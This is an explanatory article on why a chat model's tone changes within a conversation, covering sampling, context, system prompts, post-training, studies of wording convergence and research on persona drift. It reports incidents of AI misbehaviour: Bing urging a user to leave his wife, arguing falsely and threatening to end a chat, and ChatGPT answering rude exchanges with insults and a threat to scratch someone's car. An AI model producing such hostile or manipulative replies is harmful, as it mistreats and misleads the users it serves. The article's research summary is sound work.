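# Why a chat model's tone changes during a conversation

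## What tone and register are, and how a chat model produces each reply

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Its tone often changes within a single conversation. It may start out formal and end up chummy, or be friendly for an hour and then suddenly become guarded. Several ordinary causes can produce such a change, though users often take it as a sign that the model has come to know them, trust them or withdraw from them.

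In an invented conversation, a user writes, "Good evening. Could you please check this cover letter for errors?" and the model replies, "Certainly. The letter contains three errors, which I have listed below." Forty minutes later the user writes, "lol fixed it, ur a lifesaver", and the model replies, "Ha, happy to help! That opening line is so much stronger now." Then the user mentions three nights without sleep and wonders what the point of the interview is. The model answers, "I'm an AI system and can't provide medical care. If you are struggling, please contact a doctor or a crisis line."

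The changes in tone could have several causes that don't involve a relationship, though the user might well conclude that the model relaxed as the two of them got on and then became frightened. The model may have picked up the user's slang, an effect linguists call linguistic convergence. The change of topic from spelling to distress may also have affected the tone. If the provider had asked for a formal manner at the start, that instruction may have had less effect as the chat grew longer. Training may have favoured cheerful replies because people rate them highly. A safety rule may have applied at the end, or the provider may have sent the last message to a different model, a practice called safety routing. Some of the change may be chance, since the same message sent twice can get a stiff reply once and a friendly one the next time.

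### Tone and register

Tone is the attitude a reply conveys, which may be warm, neutral, cautious or curt. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, from casual to formal or technical, and it shows in word choice, sentence form and layout. The two are easy to confuse because they tend to change together, but a letter of condolence can be both formal and warm, while "nah, can't" is casual and curt.

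Linguists also distinguish register from style in the narrow sense, which means one person's language habits. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), which draws on the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, describes register in terms of a situation, a set of linguistic features, and the functional link between them. The features occur because they suit the situation. For example, recipes use many short commands because people read them while cooking.

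*ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) includes successive drafts of a tweet that have much the same content in two registers. The formal draft opens, "Recovery is a gradual process rather than a fixed endpoint," and the casual one opens, "Hey, recovery's not just about getting to the end". The paper's dataset holds 15,727 machine-written conversations of six exchanges each, in which a user keeps asking for revisions of one text. Labels record whether the user requested a change of tone and whether the reply then became more casual and expressive, more formal and precise, or neither. When the user requests a shift and the model makes it, the vocabulary changes but the meaning stays close, so a reply's tone can vary while its content stays roughly the same.

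In the same example, the tone also shifts without the user asking for it. After the formal rewrite, the user asks only for something shorter and more direct "for a busy feed", and the hashtags and slogan of the first draft come back. Perhaps the mention of a feed was enough to make the model write in the register of tweets, or perhaps the model reused wording from the first draft, which was still in the conversation, but we can't tell which from one example.

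A program can also detect register by counting features of a text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures features such as words of Latin origin, long words and nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, like "decision" from "decide") in model output. The output was most formal when the context set up a school setting and least formal when it set up a video blog. Subject matter also had an effect, regardless of setting. Long words made up 12–16% of the text on topics such as democracy or life expectancy, against 7–12% for vaguer "vibe" questions. The setting labelled neutral resembled news and school writing, with extra hedging, so a chat that seems to "warm up" from a neutral start is starting from a fairly formal register.

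### From context to reply

When the user presses send, software assembles the context, which is everything the model receives before it writes. It includes the provider's instructions, the earlier messages from both sides, any stored notes, anything else the provider inserts, and the new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who connect their own programs to Claude, describes the standard arrangement as "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the full conversation again with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies can store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. Even then, OpenAI bills all the earlier text as input on every turn, which suggests that the model still processes the full conversation each time.

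The model handles this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, give the example of "cat", which may be one token, and "unhappy", which may split into "un-" and "happy". From the context the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again for the token after that. For a context c and a reply made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

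P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the chance of one token given everything before it.

The picking is called sampling, and it involves chance. For example, after "lol fixed it" the model might give "Ha" a probability of 0.5, "Great" 0.3 and "I" 0.2 (these numbers are made up). Two times in ten, the reply will start with "I", which makes a formal continuation such as "I am glad the correction was successful" more likely than it would have been after "Ha". A chatty opening picked by chance can also affect later replies, because it becomes part of the context for every later answer.

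Developers can turn a setting called temperature down to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Even this does not guarantee identical replies, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, so one unexpectedly warm reply is weak evidence of anything. Small rounding differences in the arithmetic are part of the reason replies still vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors, or how many requests they handle at once, can alter the output significantly. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into a different line of reasoning.

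### What carries over from one message to the next

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine the probabilities it computes. Training sets them, and in an ordinary chat service they don't change while people talk to the model. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the stretch of text a model can refer to while writing, to a "working memory", and distinguishes it from the material the model learned from in training. OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, but that would affect a later model, not the conversation in progress.

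So anything the model carries from one message to the next has to be in the text it receives. The user may not see all of that text. For instance, models that reason before answering produce intermediate text, which OpenAI lets developers send back in encrypted form with the next request. The text also doesn't have to record a real conversation. Anthropic tells developers that they can include synthetic earlier replies that Claude never wrote. A developer can therefore give the model a long, affectionate exchange that never took place, and the model will continue from there.

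When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the oldest text drops out unless the software replaces it with a summary or fetches parts of it from storage. Sterken and Kirkpatrick point out that summaries lose nuance. A summary may well include what two parties decided but leave out how they spoke to each other.

Stored notes carry text between separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that builds up these notes from earlier chats. It also prints replies to the same question with and without them. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, the model without memory writes a competent tourist itinerary. With memory, it steers the user towards restaurants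 with proper tables "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The request had not mentioned seating, so a remark that a friend might make came from a stored note.

Claude's notes can include "communication preferences and working style", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so a new chat may open in a style the user established weeks earlier. Axios, in *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025), observed that chatbots with memory can seem overfamiliar when people mix work and personal chats. Users can inspect much of this material, but perhaps not all of it. OpenAI warns that the sources it lists under a reply may omit some of the factors that shaped the reply.

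### The system prompt

The context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or developer that the user does not normally see. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use one to supply the current date and encourage certain habits, and that Anthropic revises it from time to time. These instructions can directly affect tone. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a new request for focused and brief answers in the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. When Willison asked the model about a rule missing from that prompt, it described further unpublished blocks, including notes on memory and tools. A model's description of its own context is not proof, but this one fits the product's features. On recent Claude models, developers can also add a system instruction partway through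 a conversation, with the same authority as the original ones, so the tone can change because of an instruction the user never saw.

*The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) tested a companion chatbot whose tone was set by hidden instructions. One version kept a single instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other, software analysed the user's last five messages before each reply, counting pronouns, articles and similar small words, and turned the result into an instruction at the start of the system prompt. A user who wrote informally might trigger an instruction to be casual, friendly and social. Participants did not know which version they had, and a change in the instruction could easily have felt like the chatbot warming to them.

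### Post-training

A chat model is first pre-trained to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including books, articles, code and forum arguments. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights so that the Assistant's lines come closer to what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) regard the result as a character, the assistant persona, which the model learned to write much as it learned to write the people in its training text. They are unsure how complete this account is. It would explain why a reply can sound moved or amused even if no one trained the model to react that way, since a person in the Assistant's place would probably sound the same. Some of the warmth is deliberate, though. Anthropic says it trains Claude to respond warmly and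 empathetically.

Post-training can change the manner of an answer while barely changing its substance. In *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each trained further towards a different personality. All of them refuse to say where to buy steroids. The original says "I can't help with that," the sarcastic version brings up Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one gently suggests healthier approaches, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. Lambert also reports that a character set only by a system prompt breaks easily when someone tells the model to drop it, while a trained one tends to persist.

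### Relational adaptation

Relational adaptation is a change in how the model treats a user because of something in their relationship, such as trust or familiarity, and not merely because of the wording, topic or rules in force. People commonly do this with each other. Sterken and Kirkpatrick mention someone who banters with a friend and turns formal with a dean. Anyone who overheard both conversations could guess a good deal about who was who. Users make the same kind of inference from a chat model's tone.

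Sterken and Kirkpatrick doubt that models can do anything similar. They argue that system prompts and training give a model a rather fixed identity, which cannot develop across conversations into an enduring relationship. They may overstate how fixed it is. For example, they hold that a user cannot talk a model into sarcasm without a jailbreak (a trick for getting round its rules), but the replies in *ConvoDrift* become casual on a plain request. However, a model that changes register when asked is following an instruction, so the change is not evidence about trust.

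Relational adaptation is a separate cause only if it affects replies in ways that the other causes don't explain. A test could compare two conversations with the same model, instructions, topic and latest message, and with equally warm and slangy wording up to that point. In only one would the earlier text show that the user has confided in the model for months and has proved reliable. If the replies still differed, over enough repetitions to rule out chance, familiarity would be a serious candidate. Matching the conversations is hard because people who trust each other also write differently, and only controlled tests can separate the effects of trust and wording. Stored notes raise the same problem, because a real memory file may contain both instructions about register, such as "Prefers informal replies", and information about a relationship, such as "has talked with the model every day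 since March".

Because the model's weights are fixed during a chat, such a test could not distinguish the effect of a real shared history from that of a word-for-word forgery, since both give the model the same input. If a relationship does affect the replies, it can do so only through what the text conveys about it.

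## Copying the user's wording: measurements on real ChatGPT conversations

Copying the user's wording could fully explain why a chat model's tone loosens up when the user's does. People also pick up each other's wording, largely without noticing. Because this linguistic convergence often goes with rapport, users may take the model's copying as a sign that it likes them.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this copying in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, for which researchers ran public chatbots on OpenAI's models and kept the transcripts of people who opted in. Blevins took conversations of two to ten exchanges, up to 5,000 each in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish, though Italian and Turkish had only about 2,500 each. For comparison, Blevins used two English collections of conversations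 between people. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations by learners of English, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus contains chats in which people help each other with computer problems.

### How the measure works

The study counts function words and common nouns. Function words are small grammatical words that people choose mostly without thinking. Blevins sorts them into nine classes: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, negations and quantifiers such as "some". The nouns are the 100 most frequent in each collection, limited where possible to those that have a synonym, so that using the same noun as the other speaker is a choice.

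For any one feature, the convergence score is

P(reply has the feature | the message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

ChatGPT scored .213 for negation in English. As a made-up example that gives the same score, suppose that in 1,000 exchanges, 300 of the users' messages contain a negation such as "not" or "never", and 600 of the replies do. Of the 300 messages with a negation, 244 get a reply that also has one. The score is 244/300 − 600/1,000, or .813 − .600 = .213. If the user's wording made no difference, only about 180 of those 300 replies would contain a negation. Subtracting the rate for all replies gives a score of zero to a model that writes "not" in every reply, which would otherwise get a perfect score.

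### ChatGPT copies more than people do

The English scores were as follows.

| Who is replying | Function words (mean) | Negation alone | Nouns (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| ChatGPT's users | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| DailyDialog speakers | .036 | −.005* | .132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking | .022 | .012* | .104 |
| Ubuntu, person helping | .020 | .011* | .103 |

*Not significantly different from zero.

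ChatGPT's score was about twice its users' on function words and three times theirs on nouns. The users scored about the same as people do with each other. The pattern held in all eight languages. ChatGPT's mean for function words ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian, always at least 95% higher than the users' mean. English fell in the middle of that range, so the copying doesn't seem to depend on how much text in a language the model saw in training.

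Some of the gap between ChatGPT and its users may come from the length of the replies. In the made-up example, calculating the score in reverse, from the reply to the user's message, gives 244/600 − 300/1,000 = .107. The user's score is half the model's, even though the link between the two texts is the same, because short messages contain fewer negations than long replies. (The real users' scores compare a reply with the user's next message, so the two directions would not correspond as closely.) The comparison with human dialogue is also rough because the English WildChat messages average about 210 tokens, against 14 in DailyDialog and 20 in the Ubuntu chats.

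Another weakness of the noun score is that it rises when the model stays on topic. "Code", "function" and "error" are on the English list, and the answer to a question about an error in some code will naturally mention errors and code. The same may be true of negation to some extent, because an answer about why a program does not run is likely to describe what it does not do. The other function words are better evidence of style, and their scores are much lower. For prepositions, ChatGPT's score is .022, barely above the users' .018.

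The study also did not count exclamation marks, emoji or "lol". It shows that ChatGPT copies some elements of the user's register. It is reasonable to expect that warmth or curtness follows, but the scores don't measure it.

### The copying does not grow with the conversation

Blevins also calculated the score separately for each turn and found no consistent rise as conversations went on. Of the 32 possible trends (eight languages, two kinds of words and two speakers), only ten were statistically significant, some rising and others falling. For English function words, ChatGPT's score changed by −.0006 per turn, which is indistinguishable from no change. Its noun score rose slightly in English, by .0084 per turn, but fell by .0529 per turn in Chinese.

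For anyone who thinks a model has warmed to them, the most important result is that later replies in these transcripts generally don't follow the user's wording more closely than earlier ones. If copying reflected growing familiarity, the tenth reply should follow the user's wording more closely than the second.

Even so, the two sides' language can grow more alike while the rate of copying stays the same, as Blevins points out. If a user brings four new expressions into each message and the model picks up one of them each time, the rate is always one in four. But the model's replies stay in the context, so it may keep using the expressions it has already picked up, and after ten exchanges its replies could contain ten of them. To the user, that could easily feel like the way friends come to share a vocabulary.

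Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, found a change over time, but on the users' side. They took 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from a later version of WildChat, each with at least five exchanges. For every turn, they calculated how often ten kinds of function words occurred and compared these frequencies with those in the other side's previous turn. They then made the same comparison with a random turn from someone else's conversation. Any two English texts are somewhat similar, so the difference between the two results shows how much of the similarity is specific to the conversation.

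For GPT-4o, the difference was .171 at the first reply, then averaged .068 over the next ten replies with almost no trend (+.0002 per turn). (Blevins's .068 is on a different scale, so the match is a coincidence.) So the model adapted most strongly to the user's opening message. The users started lower, with an average of .037, but their similarity to the model rose by about .004 per turn. Only "you", "I" and their related forms were responsible for that rise.

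The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Blevins's score depends only on whether a word class appears in the message and in the answer. If a user writes "I" eight times in an early message and once in a late one, both messages count the same. Chen and colleagues measure frequency, so they would record a drop. They also compare each speaker with someone else's conversation partner, while Blevins compares replies to messages that contain a given word class with replies in general.

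The rise in similarity that Chen and colleagues found is small, and part of it may have little to do with the model. Their users wrote "I" less as conversations went on, which made their wording more like GPT-4o's, since it seldom uses the word. But people in recorded telephone calls between strangers also said "I" less over time. Similarity increased in only 50.2% of the GPT-4o conversations, and conversations about coding showed no upward trend. The trend was strongest in a mixed group that included translation, brainstorming, role-play and casual chat. Still, if a user feels after ten exchanges that they and the model have come to talk alike, these results suggest that most of the recent change was in the user's wording.

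In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) found that GPT-4o did become steadily more like its partner, which seems to contradict this, but the partner was another copy of GPT-4o. They wrote 17 descriptions of ways of speaking, gave each to a separate copy, and had the copies discuss what makes a day a good day, without telling them to adapt. They then checked whether grammatical structures that one speaker used in the first half of a conversation appeared in the other's second half more often than structures from an unrelated conversation did. For a structure of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds of reuse by about 22%, compared with about 26% in the same analysis of human telephone calls.

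In a second test, they ran 520 conversations between the same two characters and compared the grammar of both sides in stretches of 200 words. The two sides became more alike throughout, with the largest change near the beginning. This could also happen without either side copying the other, if both instances of GPT-4o gradually lost their assigned ways of speaking and returned to the model's usual manner. The first test is less open to this objection, because a general return to the usual manner would make speakers in unrelated conversations more alike too.

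### Why a text predictor copies, and what post-training adds

Copying is expected from a program that learned to predict text, because most documents keep one style throughout. A forum post that starts with "ngl this phone sucks" is unlikely to continue with "the aforementioned device", so a model predicts better if it gives a high probability to continuations in the same style. In a chat, the earlier text includes the user's messages, so the model's replies tend towards the user's style.

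Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, propose this explanation after an experiment with sixteen versions of the open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They took existing dialogues from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews, showed a model at least the first five turns, and had it write the next turn in place of the original speaker. They then compared the model's line with the original on length, function words, repeated names, and how many of the words were new. In 79% of the combinations of model and dialogue collection, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had. In 62.5% it also matched the length of the previous turn more closely.

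The earlier turns also had an effect. A person's lines tend to resemble their own earlier lines more than the other speaker's, and on most measures the models reproduced this pattern for the speaker they were replacing. A chat model probably follows its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. That could be why GPT-4o's similarity to the user was highest in its first reply, when it had no earlier replies to follow.

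A high convergence score does not always mean copying. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The original florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while a Llama model asks about delivery. The model's reply counts as more similar to the customer's line because neither contains a quantifier, but that model used few quantifiers regardless of what the other speaker had said.

It is not known how much post-training adds to the copying. Instruction tuning is one form of post-training, and the versions of Gemma and Llama that had it mostly copied less than the versions trained only to predict text. The exception was names, which the tuned versions repeated more than people did. Blevins and colleagues think that tuning may lead a model to add new information instead of repeating the input. PsyPost reports a similar result for conversations between models, where GPT models matched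 each other's style less than other models did, probably because their training favours a neutral, helpful tone.

But post-training can also reward a model for matching the user. *LikeBench* (2025), which tests how likable a chatbot is, scores how well it matches the user's formality. When a user writes "I just watched 40 year old virgin movie, lmao", a reply full of slang, jokes and an "xD" gets five out of five, and a stiff summary of the film gets two. Training a model to do well on such a test would train it to copy. The WildChat transcripts can't show which effect is stronger in ChatGPT, because every model in them had already been through post-training. Blevins leaves the question to future work.

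### Newer models

Blevins used transcripts only from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models. The same measurement could be repeated on somewhat newer models with *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, a larger version of WildChat released in August 2025, which includes about 2.5 million conversations with GPT-4o and 950,000 with GPT-4.1 mini. Other studies from 2026 have mixed results, partly because they measure other aspects of language.

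Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, compared the complexity of each speaker's sentences. One of their measures counts the levels of words that depend on other words in a sentence. They divided each conversation into eight phases and checked whether the gap between the two speakers narrowed. It did in several collections of human conversations. For example, people explaining a board game gradually simplified their sentences, bringing them closer in complexity to their listeners'. In English and German chats between people and models, none of the individual measures showed significant convergence, but comparing all the measures together did reveal a pattern.

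This conflicts with Blevins less than it seems to. A model can reuse someone's words in sentences that are much longer and more elaborate than theirs. Also, a test for a narrowing gap would not detect adaptation that happens entirely in the model's first reply.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* reports a similar pattern in a larger collection of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. The user and the AI converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in wording about 57% of the time. When one side did adapt to the other, it was mostly the AI. So the model can do most of the adapting even though many conversations end with the two sides writing less alike than before.

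Models may also copy a style badly. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) tested whether four models could write like richer and poorer communities on Reddit and YouTube. The models adjusted their style somewhat but had trouble with formality. For example, their use of contractions followed the reverse of the human pattern. They often produced something closer to a caricature than to how people in those communities write. A user who writes casually might therefore get a reply in a casual style that nobody they know uses.

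*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people who talk together often settle on shared expressions for things, as do models that talk to other models, but people and models did not do so with each other. So repeating the user's word for something differs from developing a private shorthand together, even if the two look alike for a few turns.

### Rude and frustrated users

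If models copy tone as well as words, an angry user should get an angry reply. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, gave ChatGPT 4.0 real disputes one turn at a time and tracked its answers. Tantucci told GMX that the model mirrored the tone of the exchanges and became more hostile as they went on. In some cases it went further than the people had, with personal insults and a threat to scratch someone's car. The researchers see a conflict between training that discourages rudeness and a design that imitates human conversation, where people tend to be rude in return.

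Unlike the copying in WildChat, this hostility increased over the conversation. But the context also contained more hostile text each time the model wrote, which would make another insult more likely. The experiment gave the model a quarrel to respond to, which is different from a user swearing at an assistant because a spreadsheet formula won't work.

For that more ordinary situation, the available evidence shows little copying. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested models that take spoken input by giving them the same requests in a neutral or frustrated voice, and in neutral or frustrated wording. When asked about the speaker's tone, six commercial models could often label frustrated wording correctly. Yet none of the models tested detectably changed the style of its replies in response to the voice or the wording. The researchers measured style by word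 count and by the presence of soothing phrases such as "sorry" or "I understand", so they could have missed a slightly cooler tone. The requests also came from a test of how well models follow exact instructions, which leaves less room for the tone to vary than a chat does.

Older findings are mixed. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that chatbots have over-corrected in response to negative messages and have also mirrored a user's negative tone for a while. Other recent work on rudeness doesn't address the tone of replies. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), for instance, tested prompts in seven tones on newer models but scored only whether the answers were correct. Rude prompts improved accuracy slightly in some cases and reduced it in others.

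### When instructions and the user's style pull in different directions

Copying is easy to confuse with following instructions. In the *ConvoDrift* dataset, users ask for the changes of tone, and Kotalawala and colleagues kept only conversations with several such changes. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the replies and GPT-5 nano labelled them. Three people checked 850 of the conversations, with high agreement. The dataset is useful for studying how a model carries out a request for a new tone, but it can't show whether the model would have changed its tone without one. Real transcripts contain both requested changes and copying, and a single message can invite both, as when a user asks for a casual tone by writing "make it less stuffy lol".

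The system prompt may also tell the model to match the user. The companion chatbot in *The Adaptation Paradox* matched its users because hidden instructions told it which style to use, and some providers have written rules that tie the model's use of emoji or swearing to the user's. WildChat does not record such settings, and Chen and colleagues mention that they might have strengthened GPT-4o's adaptation in its first reply.

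A system prompt can also work against the user's style. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, the system prompts described the user incorrectly. One told the model that it was a cheerful helper for young children, but the user, played by another AI model, talked about pensions. Llama 3.3 70B generally followed its instructions, sometimes even when the user directly asked for something different. DeepSeek v4 Pro, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was less consistent. In one case, its reasoning described the user's financial planning as complicated adult matters and included a plan to explain it in terms suitable for a child. In another, the system prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, but the user's messages didn't fit that description, and the model concluded in its reasoning that it could drop its assigned role.

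The models kept to a stated age or level of English more firmly than to a stated level of expertise. That might be because users who need simpler or more advanced information tend to ask for it, whereas few users say that they are adults. The experiment was small, with sixteen scenarios for Llama and only seven completed for DeepSeek, each run once. The AI models that played the users kept making direct requests when they were supposed to give only hints, and the model that scored the replies sometimes counted obeying such a request as adaptation. When the experimenter added an instruction to adapt to the user's needs and level, Llama's average score unexpectedly fell from 5 to 4.25 on a scale of 1 to 9, which suggests that the scores mean little. The individual replies are better evidence, and they show that a model can produce text that correctly describes the user and still answer in the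 voice its instructions gave it.

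## Leaving the assistant persona: how the topic of a conversation changes the voice

In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told a user to leave his wife. Copying can explain why a chat model sounds like its user, but it doesn't explain this well. Later research on other models suggests that the topic of a conversation can draw a model away from its assistant persona, the helpful character it learned in post-training. Researchers call this persona drift.

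### Bing in February 2023

Soon after Microsoft opened a preview of Bing with a built-in chat model, users began to share strange replies. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of these, the chatbot demanded that one user leave his wife to pursue a relationship and expressed anxiety about being tied to a search engine. When another user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, Bing insisted that it had not come out yet. The user objected, and Bing answered, "I'm sorry, but I'm not wrong," and warned that it would end the chat unless the user apologised. GeekWire reported that a conversation with Bing unsettled the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose so deeply that he couldn't sleep.

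Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, says that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the questions. Microsoft added that this takes a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

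The post includes no measurements to support either explanation. The second, a form of copying, fits the later experiment in which ChatGPT answered insults with insults. Conversation length can't be the only cause, because in the *Avatar* argument that Willison reprinted, Bing made its false claim about the release date in its second reply.

Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, a change it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Microsoft later raised the session limit to six and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" chat tones. A short session also gives a conversation less time to move from film times to marriage or the chatbot's feelings, so a limit could help whether the cause was length, copying or topic.

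Microsoft did not mention topic as a cause, though several of the oddest replies were about the chatbot itself. For example, one user asked Bing to read an article on how to trick it into revealing its hidden instructions, and it answered that it was "immune to such attacks". Outside researchers could not look inside the model to see what had changed, as they can with models whose weights anyone can download.

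### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three chat models in *The Assistant Axis*: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If a model's activations differ consistently between two ways of behaving, the difference gives a direction in that space.

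The researchers drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, played it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the full performances and the partial ones separately, and called each average a role vector. They dropped any group with fewer than ten replies, which left 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from each model in its default state.

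They used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the roles. Suppose a tailor records the height, arm length and leg length of 400 people. The three measurements tend to rise and fall together, so a single number, overall size, captures most of the differences between people. Overall size is the first principal component, the direction in which the points representing the people are most spread out. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. The method also works with thousands of numbers instead of three.

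The roles differed in fairly few ways. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation between role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component had analytical or helpful roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and characters such as bard, ghost and bohemian at the other. The models' default replies were only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role at the analytical or helpful end. On the other leading components, they were well inside the range of roles.

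Lu and colleagues concluded that the first component roughly measures how much a character resembles the assistant. They then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations of default replies) − (average of the fully role-playing vectors)

They calculated v separately for each layer. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in every model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. They recommend using the difference of averages for other models because the first component may not represent the same thing in them.

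A reply's position on the axis is its projection, which measures how far its average activations extend in the direction of v. In a made-up model with only two activations, default replies might average (4, 1) and role-played replies (1, 1). These averages differ only in the first number, so the axis follows that number alone. A reply at (2, 5) therefore has a projection of 2, which is nearer the role-playing end.

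If the second number in this example represented warmth, a reply could become much warmer without moving along the axis. The real axis runs from traits such as transparent, grounded and flexible at the assistant end to traits such as enigmatic, subversive and dramatic at the other, rather than from cold to warm. In Llama, the default state resembles patient and supportive characters. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, a separate component in Qwen and Llama ran from warm and approachable to specialised and intellectual. A model can therefore become friendlier while remaining the assistant, and it can also leave the assistant persona for a character that isn't friendly.

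### The mystical voice

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering the models, which means adding a multiple of v to a model's activations while it writes. They told the models to act as economists, mentors, statisticians and other ordinary professionals, then asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models often played the role but still identified themselves as AI.

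Moderate steering away from the assistant persona made the models more likely to take on the character they were given. Qwen tended to produce human life stories. Its normal reply in the role of a mentor was that a team at Alibaba had created it, but its steered reply described a childhood in a small Alabama town that smelled of magnolia blossoms. Gemma tended to produce nonhuman characters, and Llama produced human and nonhuman ones about equally often.

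With stronger steering, the models moved towards a mystical, theatrical style, whatever role they had been given. Asked whether it was a large language model, Gemma, in the role of a statistician, answered, "Sample size, the very breath of significance, whispers its secrets to me." Llama, in the role of a strategic planner, normally called itself Ethan Thompson. Under steering, it called itself Ka'zion, which it described as a name from the whispers of the cosmos.

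Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, suggests that many kinds of role-playing may share this style at the extreme. *Many Are My Names* (2026) isolated internal features that steer a model between assistant and role-play, and found that features involved in storytelling also moved it toward role-play. Playing a character and narrating a story may therefore rely partly on the same mechanisms, which could be why a model far from the assistant persona starts to write like a fantasy novel.

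The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. Lu and colleagues also took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer versions that had not been post-trained. Steering towards the assistant end made these models more likely to complete "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant and less likely to mention a religious purpose. Post-training probably built the assistant largely from human characters that the model had already learned.

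Steering changes a model's activations directly instead of through a user's messages, so these experiments show how the axis can affect a model's style, but not that an ordinary conversation would take it to the same extreme.

### Topics that move a model

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the philosophy of AI. They tested all three models, with other AI models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) taking turns as the user. For each subject, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. One profile was an undergraduate who wanted help with physics simulations, and another was a graduate student who turned to the model late at night because a therapist wasn't available.

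The models generally stayed within the assistant's range during coding and writing, drifting slightly. They moved much further towards the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's nature. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, but Llama moved more in discussions of AI's nature than in therapy-like conversations. Gemma also drifted somewhat during writing, probably because some users asked for particular creative voices.

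The models had no system prompt in these conversations, so the fading influence of opening instructions, another cause of persona drift, can't explain the result. Friendliness is not a good explanation either, because the simulated users were told to avoid politeness, keep pleasantries to a minimum and rarely write more than two sentences. A mention of stress also doesn't seem to be enough, since some of the coding topics involved a looming deadline or an anxious student.

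Lu and colleagues also grouped the users' messages by meaning to see which kinds preceded replies far from the assistant. Four kinds stood out:

- pressing the model to reflect on itself, as in "You're still hedging"
- asking what its existence feels like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- disclosing emotional vulnerability, as when a user described hands that shook during a pottery class

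Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end.

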